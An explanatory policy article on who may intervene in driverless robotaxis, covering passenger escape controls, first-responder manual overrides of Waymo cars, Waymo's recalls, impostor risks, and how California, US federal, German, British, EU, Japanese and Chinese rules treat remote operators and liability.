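The button would not free a car that people had surrounded. It might also conflict with other safety rules. Waymo designs its cars to stop, or stay stopped, when someone has tampered with the outside sensors, so an attacker who covered a sensor could keep the car in place. That precaution makes sense if the car cannot detect its surroundings, but a car whose sensors still work well in one direction should be able to leave that way. Zoox's design could help because its cars can drive in either direction without turning round.

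Walking-speed control would help more with hazards that do not follow the car than with an attacker, who could walk alongside. At 3 mph, a rider could move the car about 13 metres in ten seconds, enough to clear a railway track or get out of an ambulance's way. The car should keep its automatic braking on, so that the rider could not drive it into a pedestrian, and should prevent the rider from entering a lane of fast traffic. The Cybercab's joystick suggests that the hardware is not a serious obstacle. But a child could play with such a control, and a company would need to decide whether the cabin camera or a phone check was enough to prevent that.

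Requiring an operator to approve a passenger's request for control deals better with children and thieves. The company could check licences when people open an account, so a frightened rider wouldn't have to hold a card up to a camera. During an attack, the operator would only need to confirm who was in the car, look for obvious signs of drunkenness and check the street before unlocking the controls. The operator could also refuse and explain why, or stop the car once it was out of danger.

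This is the only limited option that would let a rider steer away at a useful speed when the software can't find a path. It would help few people, because the rider would need to be licensed, sober and able to get into the driver's seat, and the car would need a wheel or something equivalent. If support took 60 seconds to answer and another minute to check, the controls might have been ready in time for Fulop, but probably not for the rider who met a man with a knife. The feature would also stop working if the data link failed.

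California requires companies to make their passenger safety measures accessible to people with disabilities, as the California Public Utilities Commission noted when it approved Waymo's plan. A blind rider could use a "leave now" button with a spoken confirmation, but could not safely use a steering wheel. Companies should therefore build the button first. They could then test letting passengers drive with an operator's approval, using volunteers on a closed track in cars that still have a wheel, before deciding whether to offer it to the public.

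## When may police and firefighters take over a driverless car?

Police and firefighters can drive some robotaxis that passengers aren't allowed to drive. If a Waymo car with a steering wheel is in the way, an officer can ask Waymo to switch off the automated driving system, then get in and move the car. An officer in Austin, Texas, did this early on 1 March 2026, after a downtown shooting that killed three people and injured at least 14, according to WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*.

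A Waymo car picking up a passenger near the scene tried to make a U-turn and stopped sideways across the road, with an ambulance behind it. A bystander filmed the next two minutes or so. The times below come from Axios and are approximate.

| Time in the video | What happened |
|---|---|
| Start | A woman pleads with the car to go, and a man suggests getting into it |
| 30 seconds | A police officer arrives and scans a code on the car with his phone to reach Waymo |
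| 1 minute | The officer gets into the front seat |
| Nearly 2 minutes | He has switched the car to manual with Waymo's help and driven it into a parking garage |

Waymo said the whole episode lasted less than three minutes. Switching the car to manual mode and driving it away took about as long as waiting for the officer and getting him inside.

Christa Stedman, a captain in the local ambulance service, said the car briefly interfered with one ambulance's access but did not significantly affect patient care. In Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026), she credited the officer with moving the car quickly so that her crews could proceed. Axios later reported that the ambulance had looked for another route, so the override may have helped the vehicles behind it more than the ambulance itself.

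Police and firefighters also tried to wave other Waymo cars through an intersection, apparently during the same emergency. Matt Holmes, a fire battalion chief, told The Austin Chronicle that they tried without success for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light. The cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote assistance.

### How a manual override works

Police and firefighters can stop a Waymo car from driving off much more easily than they can drive it away. The car will not drive itself while a door is open, it is in Park, the parking brake is on or an airbag has gone off. Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), written for its Jaguar cars, therefore tells responders to open a door and keep it open until they have shut the car down. Waymo can unlock the doors remotely, and responders can break a window if they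 need to get in at once.

Driving the car requires the company's permission. While the software is driving, the gear selector, parking brake and start button do not respond to a person in the driver's seat. An officer has to take these steps:

1. Call Waymo's emergency line, or press one of the buttons on the steering wheel that start a call.
2. Give a name and agency and, if calling by phone, identify the car by its number plate or location.
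3. Ask the staff to authorise manual mode, and prove their identity if asked.
4. Try to change gear, which works only if the switch has succeeded, and then drive.

According to the guide, responders who cannot reach Waymo in an emergency may move the car by other "appropriate means", though this will probably damage the sensors. A fire crew could presumably drag it aside.

9to5Google (2019) reported that an earlier guide, for Waymo's Chrysler minivans, described a combination of steering-wheel buttons that put the car into manual mode. In the 2025 guide, the buttons start a call instead. If the old combination worked without approval, Waymo has accepted slower takeovers to keep strangers from driving its cars.

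Waymo (2024) lists "secure protocols" for manual takeover among the features it developed through research with emergency officials and closed-course tests. The certification firm TÜV SÜD found the company's first-responder programme consistent with industry standards. Waymo's list also includes responding to hand signals in real time, which its cars failed to do in Austin 15 months later, so the audit was a poor guide to how they would behave in a crowded emergency.

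### Cars without a steering wheel

An officer can't drive a Zoox car because it has no driving controls. Tesla's Cybercab has an on-screen joystick that an officer might be able to use if Tesla unlocked it, but the officer might be steering by touchscreen for the first time while an ambulance waits.

If a driverless car has no usable controls, responders depend on the company's remote operators to move it. If the data link has failed, or the software can't find a way out, somebody has to tow or drag the car. The Texas firefighters who asked federal regulators to require steering wheels had a good reason, although a small controller that plugs into the car might meet the same need. The controller would have to work without a data link and be the same for every make, since a fire engine can't carry a different device for each company.

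### California's rules since July 2026

California's rules for emergencies grew out of complaints by San Francisco officials. The state legislature passed a law in 2024, and the DMV adopted the detailed regulations in April 2026. Since 1 July, companies have had to keep an emergency telephone line open whenever their cars are on public roads, and answer it within 30 seconds. The person who answers must know what is happening around the car. Responders standing beside the car must also be able to reach such a person within 30 seconds over a two-way voice link.

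Responders may move a car themselves or direct the company to move it. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists access to manual override systems among the requirements. But according to the California State Assembly, companies have to explain an override and help responders use it only if the car has one. A company that leaves out manual controls therefore has fewer duties, though responders may need more help with its cars.

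The 30-second rule addresses waits like the 53-minute one during San Francisco's power cut. It would have made little difference in Austin, where the officer contacted Waymo and got into the car in about half a minute. Most of the remaining delay came from switching the car to manual, and the state's published summaries mention no time limit for that. Adding a limit of 30 seconds from the officer's request to working controls would be useful.

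Local emergency officials can also declare a temporary zone that robotaxis must not enter. The company has two minutes after receiving the order to direct its cars to leave. If cars stay in or enter the zone, the DMV can restrict or suspend the company's permit. Previously, cities in California and Texas could generally only ask companies for changes, according to WIRED.

Such an order should work well for a wildfire or a power cut, when officials know the area and more cars would otherwise keep arriving. It is less useful in the first minutes of a shooting, before officials have had time to draw a boundary, and it cannot free a car already stuck across a road. Cars leaving together could also block incoming fire engines. Someone running from a gunman might see the car they had booked drive away, so it would make sense to let a car collect a waiting rider on its way out.

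Outsiders can't easily check whether companies comply. Companies' reports on immobilisations should eventually show how often overrides are necessary and how long they take. But the state's summaries list no requirement to report how quickly companies answer emergency calls or how soon their cars leave a closed zone. The simplest remedy would be for companies to publish both figures every month.

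Police can now also issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer believed the car had put someone in danger. The rules set no penalty for a notice, whereas a human driver would face a fine.

### The federal letter of 8 July

A week after California's deadline, the federal safety regulator, NHTSA, wrote to driverless car developers. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, described a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders. In the letter, NHTSA (2026) said it had documented cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

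Morrison rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases", and called a car's inability to handle them a "functional insufficiency". He pointed out that human drivers who obstruct responders can be fined or even jailed. In his letter, he asked companies to put their resources into the problem immediately and promised meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

The letter had little force of its own. It named no company, gave no count of incidents and set no deadline for a fix, although NHTSA said it would use its enforcement powers against developers that left serious problems unsolved. Neither the agency nor the companies appear to have published what they said at the meetings. NHTSA's accompanying press release, *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, mentions longer-term work on national performance standards and on the first major federal guidance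 for developers since 2017.

Morrison was right to concentrate on the cars' own behaviour, because police and firefighters override a car only after it has got in the way. The problem he described was an old one. Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* examined it in 2023, after a Forbes reporter had obtained San Francisco fire department reports on more than 60 incidents that year involving Cruise or Waymo cars. Some were fairly harmless, but in one disputed case a Cruise car stood for more than six minutes at a scene that an ambulance was trying to leave.

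### Waymo's two recalls in November

On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, one about closed freeway lanes and one about intersections where people direct traffic by hand. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), each recall covers 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet.

Waymo counted eight cases of its cars entering closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. It updated the software on 6 November to reduce the problem, but three more cars drove into a coned-off closure on 9 November (Wilkins 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Including the entries in April and May, the total since the spring is at least 24. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 cases covered by the November recall. It has no final fix yet and is keeping its cars off freeways, as California had already ordered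 it to do in that state.

Waymo's recall over hand-directed traffic followed a collision. A Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers says the fault was failing to stay stopped for police hand signals, so the car probably moved off when it could no longer see the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.

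A human driver who has been told to stop remembers the instruction and waits, even if a passing bus hides the officer. Software needs a similar rule that keeps an order to stop in force until the officer cancels it or a remote operator confirms that the officer has gone. The car would sometimes wait for an officer who had walked away, but that is much less dangerous than driving into a junction that the police are keeping clear for a fire engine.

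Officers on a freeway can also control a driverless car by simply blocking it with their patrol cars. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that when a Waymo car tried to get past a traffic break on Interstate 280 in November, officers closed the gap and the car went back into line. This worked because the car will not drive into an obstacle, which also means that a hostile person can trap its passengers by blocking its way.

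### Is the override a good use of an officer's time?

There are strong reasons to let police and firefighters drive the cars. They are at the scene, they can see what the ambulance needs, and the public can hold them accountable through their departments. Unlike a remote operator, they also have authority over everyone else in the street. In Austin, the alternative was to wait for the software to finish its U-turn or for one of Waymo's roadside workers to get through the police cordon.

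But officers at a mass shooting have more urgent work than moving a taxi. Paige Ellis, an Austin council member, called moving the cars a poor use of police and ambulance crews' time. Overrides also require enough officers. Moving one car out of a junction takes an officer a few minutes, but 20 cars stranded in a blackout could occupy a whole shift.

A company sometimes asks officers to take over its car. In August 2025, a fire near Redwood City, California, closed a road, and the highway patrol turned everyone around. A Waymo car could not turn around, so an employee asked for officers to drive it away and arrange transport for its passenger. TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* describes this case and reports at least six emergencies in which responders had to take control of a Waymo car, even though the company has a roadside team for such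 work.

Six cases are few for a fleet that gives hundreds of thousands of rides a week, but they are only the ones reporters could find, and responders do more than move cars. Austin has logged 248 incidents with driverless cars since 2023, including collisions, near misses and stalled vehicles. Responders there have also made nearly 100 welfare checks on sleeping or unresponsive riders, according to OECD's *Sleeping Robotaxi Passengers Trigger Emergency Responses and Strain First Responders* (2026). Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency management department, told city leaders that a surge of such calls to 911 can delay help for people whose lives are in danger, according to WIRED.

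Cities could reasonably charge companies for this time, as many already do for repeated false burglar alarms. A fee for each car that responders have to move would give companies a reason to keep more roadside staff near busy districts. The fee should not apply when responders would have had to move the car even if a person had been driving it, such as when another driver has damaged it.

Training is a burden too. Waymo says it has trained more than 35,000 first responders in person at over 150 agencies, and it offers a free course on approaching a car, getting passengers out and disconnecting the battery, according to Smart Cities Dive. But an officer might use the procedure only once, years after the class. Waymo already has separate guides for its Jaguar and its newer Ojai vehicle, and other companies have their own. In *First Responder Interactions with Automated Vehicles*, a study for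 the Texas transport department, Trefz, Ivie and colleagues (2025) found gaps in knowledge and policy. They also helped to produce a guide to recognising the different vehicles. A single procedure that works for every make would be better than a longer guide.

Cooper Lohr of Consumer Reports told Axios that any system that can't handle flashing lights and sirens in a crisis should come off the road until the company proves that it can. This seems too strict as a rule for whole fleets, because robotaxis may prevent crashes in the meantime. It is easier to defend a narrower rule that requires a company that repeatedly blocks responders in a city to run fewer cars there or stay out of its busiest streets at night.

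Officers who arrive during an attack on a robotaxi's passengers will rarely need the override, because the car can drive off by itself once they move the attacker away.

### Impostors and misuse

Someone who pretends to be an officer may be able to use any power the police have over a driverless car. The danger depends on what the impostor could make the car do.

| Way of intervening | Check on identity | What an impostor could do |
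|---|---|---|
| Opening a door or blocking the car | None, though the doors may be locked | Keep it where it is |
| Hand signals | Only what the sensors can see | Hold the car, or wave it the wrong way |
| Calling the company | The caller's name and agency, and details of the car | Try to have the doors unlocked |
| Manual driving | The company's approval, with proof of identity if staff ask | Steal the car, perhaps with a passenger inside |
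| Closing an area | The company must recognise the sender | Clear robotaxis from a district |

None of the incidents described here involved someone impersonating an officer, but people have misused the signals that driverless cars respond to. In 2023 activists in San Francisco immobilised cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. It should at least check for crossing traffic before it moves, as a careful driver would even for a real officer, and contact a remote operator if the signal makes no sense.

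Manual driving needs the strictest identity check because a passenger may be in the back seat. But the check takes time, and an ambulance may be waiting. Companies could do most of it in advance by giving police and fire departments secure logins, so that they could verify a caller through the officer's phone or radio. A physical key would be faster and work without a phone network, but a key shared by thousands of responders would soon be copied.

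Real officers can misuse the power too. Waymo's staff can unlock the doors and lower the windows so that police can talk to the people inside. In an ordinary taxi, the driver or passenger would decide whether to open the door, and could ask why. A company should therefore record who asked for the doors to be unlocked and why. It should also tell the riders over the speakers that it has confirmed the officer's identity, since a woman alone in a robotaxi at night has good reason to want that confirmation before a stranger gets into the front seat.

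### Should construction workers and bystanders have the same authority?

Construction workers already direct human drivers with signs and gestures, and a driverless car should obey them when they tell it to stop. A false order to stop usually delays the car by a minute or two. Workers have much less need to drive the cars, because they can call the company or the police if one gets stuck. Few of them would have the training to do so anyway.

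Road crews most need a way to keep cars out. A crew can do little about a robotaxi that has already passed its cones, but a call to the company could protect the crew from the next one, and on 9 November there were three. Registered contractors should therefore be able to report a closure to every robotaxi company at once. The companies should then route their cars around it until somebody has checked it, which would mean a detour if the report were false.

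Bystanders now have the least power over a driverless car. *Motor1*'s "The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move" describes a woman who waited 50 minutes behind two Waymo cars stopped at a green light before calling the police. The man in Austin who suggested getting into the car could not have driven it, because the controls would not have responded to him. That was probably for the best, since he might have been drunk, or the shooter might have tried to escape in the car.

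But bystanders often arrive before the police, and in Austin they were there at least half a minute earlier. They should be able to use the code on the window to reach someone at the company, through a separate queue that gives responders' calls priority. If the car were stuck on a railway line and could not drive itself off, the operator could get any passengers out, release the brakes and ask people nearby to push. They would not need a licence or a login to do so, and a thief would have little use for a car that moved only as fast as a few people could push it.

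## What do the laws say about who may intervene?

California's rules specify in detail what remote operators must be able to do, but mostly let companies decide when they should do it. The California DMV finalised the rules in April 2026. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* covers test cars, and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* covers cars in ordinary commercial service. Article 3.8 adopts Article 3.7's requirements for remote staff, so their duties are the same for both kinds of car.

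### Remote drivers and remote assistants in California

In the regulations, as in J3016, a remote driver performs part or all of the driving task in real time or takes over when the automated driving system fails. A remote assistant only gives the car information or advice, which can include new goals or tasks.

According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the industry objected that the first draft did not match its standards, so the department amended both definitions.

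The definitions give some support to Koopman's argument that advice can be a form of driving. California counts recognising objects, classifying them and planning manoeuvres as parts of the driving task. An agent who tells a car that a school bus is not loading has classified an object, and one who draws a path has planned a manoeuvre. Under a literal reading of the definitions, either could be remote driving. But almost anything a remote assistant did would then count as driving, so the DMV presumably means that an assistant advises while the software performs the task.

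The horn is harder to explain this way because California also lists sounding it as part of the driving task. An agent who honks at a man beside the car is performing that small part of the task directly, not advising the software. Requiring a remote driver's permit for this would be absurd, especially as Waymo's safety plan includes the horn among its responses to hostile people. The DMV could easily add an exception.

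Repositioning could count as either remote driving or remote assistance. The DMV's reporting rules distinguish between a car that a remote driver drives away and one that moves "by command issued by the remote assistant". Tesla's direct control would clearly be remote driving, while Waymo's 2 mph prompt could count as a command if the software still does the driving. The regulations set no speed or distance limit for either, but companies that use remote driving must tell the DMV which tasks their remote drivers may perform and in what circumstances.

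### The power to stop a car

Remote drivers and assistants must both be able to bring a car to a controlled stop "in its current travel path" and keep it there with automated driving switched off. The regulations do not specify when to use this power or how quickly the car must respond.

Stopping in its current path is the simplest maneuver for the car, but it can leave passengers in a lane with moving traffic. For a car in a freeway construction zone, like Elliot Slade's, an order to slow down and leave at the next exit would probably be safer, but the regulations do not require companies to provide one.

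During a traffic stop, remote staff may not move a car unless an officer tells them to. This prevents a company from driving a car away from the police, but it also means an operator who sees a lorry approaching from behind should ask the officer before moving the car.

Because stopping a car remotely depends on the data link, companies must monitor the link continuously, use a redundant network, and explain what the car does when the connection weakens or fails.

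### Who can work as a remote operator?

California sets much stricter conditions for remote drivers than for assistants.

| Requirement | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| State permit | Yes | No |
| Driving licence | Valid for at least the past three years | Valid now |
| Driving record | At most one violation point, no at-fault crash causing injury or death, and no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No requirement |
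| Training | Certification for each type of task | Certification for each type of request |
| Fatigue | The company must assess the risk and explain how it will reduce it | No requirement |

The classification of an operator's work therefore affects who may do it. Someone with a recent drink-driving conviction could not drive a robotaxi remotely, but could advise one if they still had a valid licence. The difference is hard to defend when an assistant's answer determines whether a car passes a school bus. The lack of a fatigue requirement for assistants is also a weakness, because they do most of the remote work in American robotaxi fleets and some work through the night.

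California requires companies to explain how they decide how many assistants to have on duty and how they assign requests, but it doesn't set a minimum number of operators per car. Their safety case, the structured argument that their cars are safe enough, must also describe response times and give the average and maximum latency between the car and the assistant.

This should give the DMV some of the information that companies withheld from Senator Markey, but the public may not see it. Companies can mark material as confidential and submit a redacted version for release, though they must justify each redaction. The DMV should be sceptical if a company claims that its worst-case latency is a trade secret, since May Mobility and Zoox have already published theirs.

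### What the immobilisation reports will show

Companies must report immobilisations, which are stops in a live lane that end only when someone retrieves or drives the car. The term does not refer to deliberate remote stops. Companies testing driverless cars report immobilisations monthly. Companies with deployed fleets report them quarterly, starting with the first full quarter after the regulations took effect.

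Each report gives the time and place of the stop, the speed limit, and how the car eventually left. The options include a remote driver, a command from a remote assistant, a first responder, a company employee sent to the scene, and a tow truck.

Under the definition, it is unclear whether a stop counts as an immobilisation if the car leaves on a remote assistant's command, because the car has neither needed retrieval nor had a human driver. If one company reported all such stops and another reported none, the second would look more reliable even if its cars got stuck just as often. The DMV needs to decide whether these stops count before anyone compares the companies.

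The reports should still help to test the case for letting operators drive stopped cars away remotely. That case will be much stronger if the reports show that many cars stand in fast traffic for half an hour until an employee arrives, but the extra risk of hacking will be harder to justify if nearly all the cars leave within a few minutes.

The reports will contain much less information about attacks. The required details do not include whether anyone was in the car or whether a person was blocking it, so a report could record a frightening attack in the same way as an ordinary breakdown.

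### What passengers may do in California

The DMV defines a passenger as an occupant with no role in operating the car while automated driving is on. A passenger may summon the car or enter a destination, but does not monitor or drive it. A company testing a car may let someone operate it only if the company has authorised that person and identified them to the DMV.

Article 3.8 contains no equivalent ban for deployed cars. If a licensed rider switched off automated driving and took the wheel, the rider would become the "driver" under the state's definition. The DMV's regulations therefore do not clearly prevent Waymo from letting a rider drive once an operator approves, and the main obstacle for now is Waymo's own policy.

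The same could be true of a car without a steering wheel. California defines a driver's seat as any sitting or standing position inside the car from which a person can perform the driving task. If Tesla let a rider use the Cybercab's on-screen joystick, the place in front of the screen might count as a driver's seat.

Passengers have no explicit right to stop the car. The regulations require a two-way link to remote staff for use when a failure "or other conditions" endanger the people inside, which should include an attack. But the 30-second limit for answering applies only to calls from emergency officials, so a passenger under attack could legally be left waiting longer than a police officer whose way is blocked.

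### What federal law would add

A draft federal bill would give passengers a clearer right to stop the car. The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated 5 January, would ban the sale of driverless passenger cars unless an occupant can order the car to reach a minimal risk condition safely and can then get out. This would help riders whose car is driving badly, but not someone like Doug Fulop, whose car had already stopped.

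In a concession to manufacturers, the draft would also bar federal safety standards from requiring manual controls intended only for a human driver in cars that have this stop function. Regulators probably could not then require the steering wheel that Texas firefighters have asked for.

The draft's main safety provisions barely mention remote operators. The draft would require a safety case covering hardware, software, testing and the car's response to possible crashes, but remote assistance is not on the list of required contents. The definition of fallback covers a person inside the car and the automated driving system, but not a remote driver. The closest provision would require a plan for dealing with cyberattacks and false commands to the vehicle.

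Another clause would treat the automated driving system as the driver whenever it is switched on. The clause is in brackets, which usually means its drafters have not settled on it. It would support the companies' position that an adviser is not driving, but leave open what happens when an operator takes over.

NHTSA is planning federal performance standards, but they are even less developed and do not yet bind anyone. The agency can already investigate and seek recalls when a defect makes a vehicle unsafe. Such a defect could include software that accepts dangerous advice, but a poorly trained or exhausted operator is harder to treat as a defect in a car.

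### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany added remote assistance to its Road Traffic Act in 2021. The Act requires every driverless car to have a technical supervisor, a person who can approve manoeuvres and deactivate automated driving. The supervisor does not have to watch the car continuously.

Suppose a lorry is unloading in a narrow street and the car can pass only by crossing a solid line. The Act handles the situation in steps:

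1. The car stops, because continuing would break a traffic rule.
2. It proposes a way past the lorry and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it.
3. The supervisor approves the manoeuvre if it does not endanger traffic.
4. The car carries it out by itself.

In some other situations that the car cannot manage, the supervisor may specify a manoeuvre instead of waiting for a proposal. The car must check the manoeuvre and refuse it if it would endanger anyone. The Act therefore seems to bar a supervisor from ordering a driverless car to push through a hostile crowd, though it would allow the supervisor to approve a clear way round.

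Supervisors must deactivate automated driving promptly when the car signals that this is necessary. They must also contact the occupants immediately when the car enters a minimal risk condition. The Act gives the occupants no role in driving.

A separate German ordinance, which took effect on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial, allows remote driving in approved areas and treats the person at the remote controls as the driver. Germany separates supervising a car from driving it remotely more clearly than California does, because the car always checks a supervisor's manoeuvre for safety, while a remote driver has a driver's ordinary legal duties.

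### The British and European rules

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car is not travelling autonomously if someone is watching it so that they can intervene immediately, even if the software is doing all the steering. A remote operator who watched the road with a finger on a brake button would therefore change the car's status, but one who waits for requests would not.

When a car has no responsible user inside, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The Act leaves most of the operator's detailed duties to later regulations, so much of what British remote staff must be able to do depends on those rules and on permit conditions. In 2025 the government said it would allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

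The European Union sets technical requirements for approving driverless vehicles in Regulation 2022/1426. The regulation allows a "remote intervention operator" to confirm a manoeuvre that a stationary car proposes, or to request a stop. The operator may also tell a stranded car to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h (nearly 4 mph). The automated driving system must perform the driving task throughout.

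This is the clearest legal limit on repositioning in any of these systems. It is between Waymo's 2 mph and Tesla's 10 mph, but European operators tell the software to move the car rather than driving it themselves.

The regulation also requires the car to have a way for occupants to request a stop and, where the safety design relies on a remote operator, a way to call that person. The operator must then have camera views of the inside and outside of the vehicle, which they would need to decide how to help a frightened passenger.

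These European rules concern whether a vehicle design is safe enough to approve. National law still determines where driverless cars may operate and who is responsible on the road.

### Japan and China

Japan amended its Road Traffic Act to allow services without a driver from April 2023. A service needs a permit and a supervisor, who may ride in the car or work at a remote monitoring station. Remote supervisors must end automated operation if their monitoring equipment stops working properly. They do not need a driving licence, because they do not drive.

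In California, by contrast, every remote assistant needs one. The Japanese rule makes sense for someone who mainly checks equipment and sends help, but it would be much less suitable for an agent who answers questions about school buses and traffic lights.

Under December 2023 guidelines from China's transport ministry, fully driverless taxis may use remote safety staff in approved areas if there is at least one person for every three cars. At that ratio, Waymo's fleet in February 2026 would have needed 1,000 people on duty instead of about 70.

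The Chinese ratio would have made a queue like the one in San Francisco much less likely. It would also make a large fleet very expensive, and most of the remote operators would usually have little to do. A limit on waiting times would be better, because companies could meet it by hiring more operators or by building cars that need less help.

### Who answers for a wrong intervention?

California's DMV regulations do not settle who pays the victim if a remote operator causes an injury. They require companies testing driverless cars to show that they can pay judgments of up to $5 million, but ordinary negligence law decides who is at fault. An employer generally has to pay for an employee's negligence at work. It is less certain whether a company has to pay for a contractor's negligence, and California allows companies to use contractors as remote staff.

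An operator's mistake can also affect a company's permit. The DMV may refuse a permit application if an act or omission by the company's employees or contractors makes its cars unreasonably dangerous, and the company cannot avoid this by blaming one of them.

Germany makes it easier for a victim to claim by generally holding the vehicle's registered keeper liable for injuries the vehicle causes, even if the keeper did nothing wrong. Compulsory insurance must also cover the technical supervisor. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 similarly makes an insurer pay first when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

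Under these systems, an injured pedestrian does not have to prove whether the software or the supervisor made the mistake. Somebody still has to work that out later, and remote driving makes this harder. In 2023 the Law Commission of England and Wales advised that remote drivers should not be liable for problems beyond their control, such as a failed connection. That is fair to the driver, provided the company becomes responsible instead.

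The table compares the legal systems on the main points. Its American federal entry describes a draft, not current law.

| Legal system | What remote operators may do | What they must be able to do | What occupants may do | Who answers for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Advise, or drive with a state permit | Stop the car in its path and help officials move it | Contact staff; no explicit right to stop or drive | The company before the DMV; negligence law in court |
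| American federal draft | Its main safety provisions set no rule | Its main safety provisions set no rule | Order a safe stop and get out | Unsettled; a bracketed clause would make the software the driver |
| Germany | Approve or specify manoeuvres; drive under a separate trial | Deactivate automated driving and contact occupants | Have no role in driving | The keeper and insurer first |
| Britain | Oversee the car for a licensed operator | Mostly left to regulations and permits | Have no duty to drive when a licensed operator oversees the trip | The insurer first, when the car is driving itself |
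| European Union | Confirm manoeuvres and order slow moves, but not drive | See inside and outside the car | Ask the car to stop | Mostly national law |
| Japan | Supervise, but not drive | End automated operation if monitoring equipment fails | Have no role in driving | Mainly the business running the car |

### Does any law protect a threatened passenger?

None of these laws specifies what a company must do when someone attacks an occupied robotaxi. The closest requirement comes from a different regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, whose *Decision Authorizing Deployment of Drivered and Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (2020) opened the way for paid driverless rides. The commission requires companies to have a passenger safety plan that explains how they will respond to unsafe situations, including hostile people inside or outside the car.

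But the company chooses the response, so Waymo can satisfy the requirement even if its staff leave the car where it is. The DMV's new regulations did not change this, because they do not affect the commission's separate requirements for robotaxis (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026).

The California Public Utilities Commission is already revising its policies for driverless passenger services, and a proposed ruling, *Track 1A Decision* (2026), appeared on 4 September. The commission could make its policies more specific by requiring each safety plan to state whether staff will move a car away from an attacker, and how close a person must be to the car for staff to refuse to move it.

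The DMV's regulations may already help passengers indirectly through 911. The regulations count dispatchers as emergency response officials, and remote staff must be able either to let such an official move the car or to make it move as the official directs. If someone attacked Fulop's car today, the dispatcher who took his call could ask Waymo to move the car.

It is uncertain how well this would work. The regulation lists the ways of helping officials with "or" between them, so a company might argue that it needs to offer only one. The software might still prevent the car from driving close to the attacker. A dispatcher cannot see the street, so they would have to rely on a frightened caller or on Waymo's staff. Even so, an official's request would make it harder for Waymo to refuse simply because of company policy. Cities and companies should practise such calls before a passenger needs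 one.

California also lets a driverless car break traffic rules when necessary for the safety of its occupants or other road users. For example, a car could cross a solid line to get away from a man with a knife. But the exception doesn't require the car to leave, and it gives no rule for weighing the passengers' safety against that of people outside.

German law covers the occupants of a stopped car more fully than California law does. Its definition of a minimal risk condition refers to the safety of the people inside, other road users and third parties, whereas California's refers only to reducing the risk of a crash. German law also requires the supervisor to contact the occupants, which would have helped Fulop. But the measures the supervisor must then take concern traffic safety, so the Act was probably written for breakdowns rather than attacks.

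### Would federal standards for remote assistance help?

Markey called for federal oversight of remote assistance and criticised how widely companies differ in where their operators work, what qualifications they require and how much latency they accept. Federal standards could reduce those differences.

National rules would suit this work because one centre can help cars in many states. The agent who wrongly cleared a Waymo car to pass a school bus in Texas was in Michigan, so a Californian rule would not have applied. There is also some public support for minimum standards. The California State Assembly cites a 2026 poll by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety in which 81 per cent of Americans were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, and 61 per cent said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. The group campaigns for such requirements, so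 its poll should be treated with some caution.

A latency limit would not have prevented the mistake in Texas, though, and a licence requirement might not have either. It would be more useful to test how often operators give wrong answers to safety-critical questions, and how long cars wait for help when many need it at once.

NHTSA mainly regulates vehicles and their equipment, while states license drivers. It could probably set standards for the data link or for how a car checks a remote operator's advice, but it might need new powers to regulate operators' licences or working hours. Federal vehicle standards can override different state standards on the same subject, so a weak national rule might undo part of California's rules.

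NHTSA should therefore start by requiring companies to report how often operators intervene, how often their advice is wrong and how often the software rejects it. Without those figures, the agency would have to guess at a reasonable standard.

### Powers that are defined, logged and revocable

Gleb Tsipursky argued in Streetsblog USA in November 2026 that powers to intervene in a robotaxi should be defined, logged and revocable. His approach could apply to police and passengers as well as remote operators.

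Defining these powers would remove some of the confusion. Riders could find out before a trip whether an operator may move the car near a hostile person, and operators would not have to make up a policy during an attack. California already requires companies to describe remote driving tasks to the DMV. A public version of these descriptions that also covered remote assistance would be useful.

A log would be especially useful after an attack. Deployed cars in California must store sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision, but that requirement does not cover an attack without a collision. A proper log would record when the passenger asked for help, what the operator could see, which command the operator sent and whether the software accepted it. Such a log could have shown whether Waymo's staff were unable to move Fulop's car or chose not to.

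The company should not have sole control of the log, since Waymo refused to give Sherman Watson the video of the attack on his car. An investigator should be able to obtain the log, and an affected rider should receive at least the parts about their trip. To protect privacy, companies could delete cabin recordings quickly when nobody reports a problem.

A remote operator's control should end once the car is out of danger, but a command to end it may not arrive if the connection fails. To avoid relying on that command, the car could take back control after, say, 20 seconds unless the operator renewed the permission. It would also need a safe way to take over halfway through a manoeuvre.

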